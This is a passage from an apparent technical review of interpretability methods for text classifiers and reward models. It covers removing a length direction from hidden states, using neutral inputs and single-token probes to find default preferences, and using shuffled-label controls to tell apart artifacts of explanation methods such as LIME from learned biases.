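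Jumelet and colleagues report similar results for a second language model, but both models were LSTMs. The method also requires choosing which products to count, and its partial scores are calculated rather than measured by running the network without its biases. It is a good way to locate a default that researchers already suspect, because Jumelet and colleagues had to decide in advance to compare singular with plural and "he" with "she".

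Fein and colleagues used a simpler technique to find length preferences inside reward models. They averaged the network's final hidden states for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers, and took the difference between the averages as a direction *p* of length 1. They then removed that direction from the hidden state *h* of any new answer:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

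Removing the length direction from the DeBERTa reward model reduced the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark from 0.611 to 0.067. This is evidence that the direction carried much of the model's length preference. Removing a direction for agreement with the user worked less well, since it also reduced agreement when the user was right. Some preferences apparently have no separate location in the network where they could be read.

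### What turns rationales into evidence about preferences

To make a claim about a model's default prediction, one has to run the model on neutral inputs. LIME's intercept isn't a reliable substitute, because it is only a regression estimate. For the toy text "Good, not bad", it was about −0.33, although the classifier outputs 0 for the empty text. The empty text alone isn't enough either, since a classifier that returns "positive" for short texts would look the same as one that returns "positive" by default. Ordinary texts of different lengths on unrelated subjects can distinguish the two. For Anchors, the equivalent step is to report the empty rule's precision next to the anchor's.

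Neutral prompts can also reveal a model's preferences for words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranked single tokens as complete answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly across ten reward models, even between models from the same developer. This method finds words that a model scores high or low without needing a text that contains them, but a word's score as a complete answer may poorly predict its effect in a paragraph.

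Claims about a model's preference for length, position or format need edits that change that property and keep everything else as constant as possible. A correlation across ordinary texts can mislead. Fein and colleagues group Skywork-Llama-8B with the newer models that penalised verbosity when correctness stayed the same, yet its rewards had a positive correlation of 0.267 with length on the benchmark they used, perhaps because the longer answers there were better. Position is easy to test by swapping the two answers and running the judge again.

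A claim that a model prefers particular words needs support from many explanations, and a check that the pattern comes from the model and not the explanation method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tested this with sequences of 20 tokens whose labels were random, so no word or position deserved more credit than another. The classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, did no better than chance, but the tokens that LIME and five other methods ranked first still followed systematic patterns across ten training runs. With ModernBERT, for example, simple gradients mostly ranked tokens near the start of the sequence first, while integrated gradients ranked full stops first more often than commas.

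Some of these patterns may come from the networks, which were pretrained on ordinary text. But the methods disagreed about the same network, so at least part of them comes from the explanation methods. If "the" or the first word of a review often ranks highly, a researcher can run the same method on a copy of the classifier trained on shuffled labels. If the pattern is just as strong there, it isn't evidence that the classifier learned a preference from its task.
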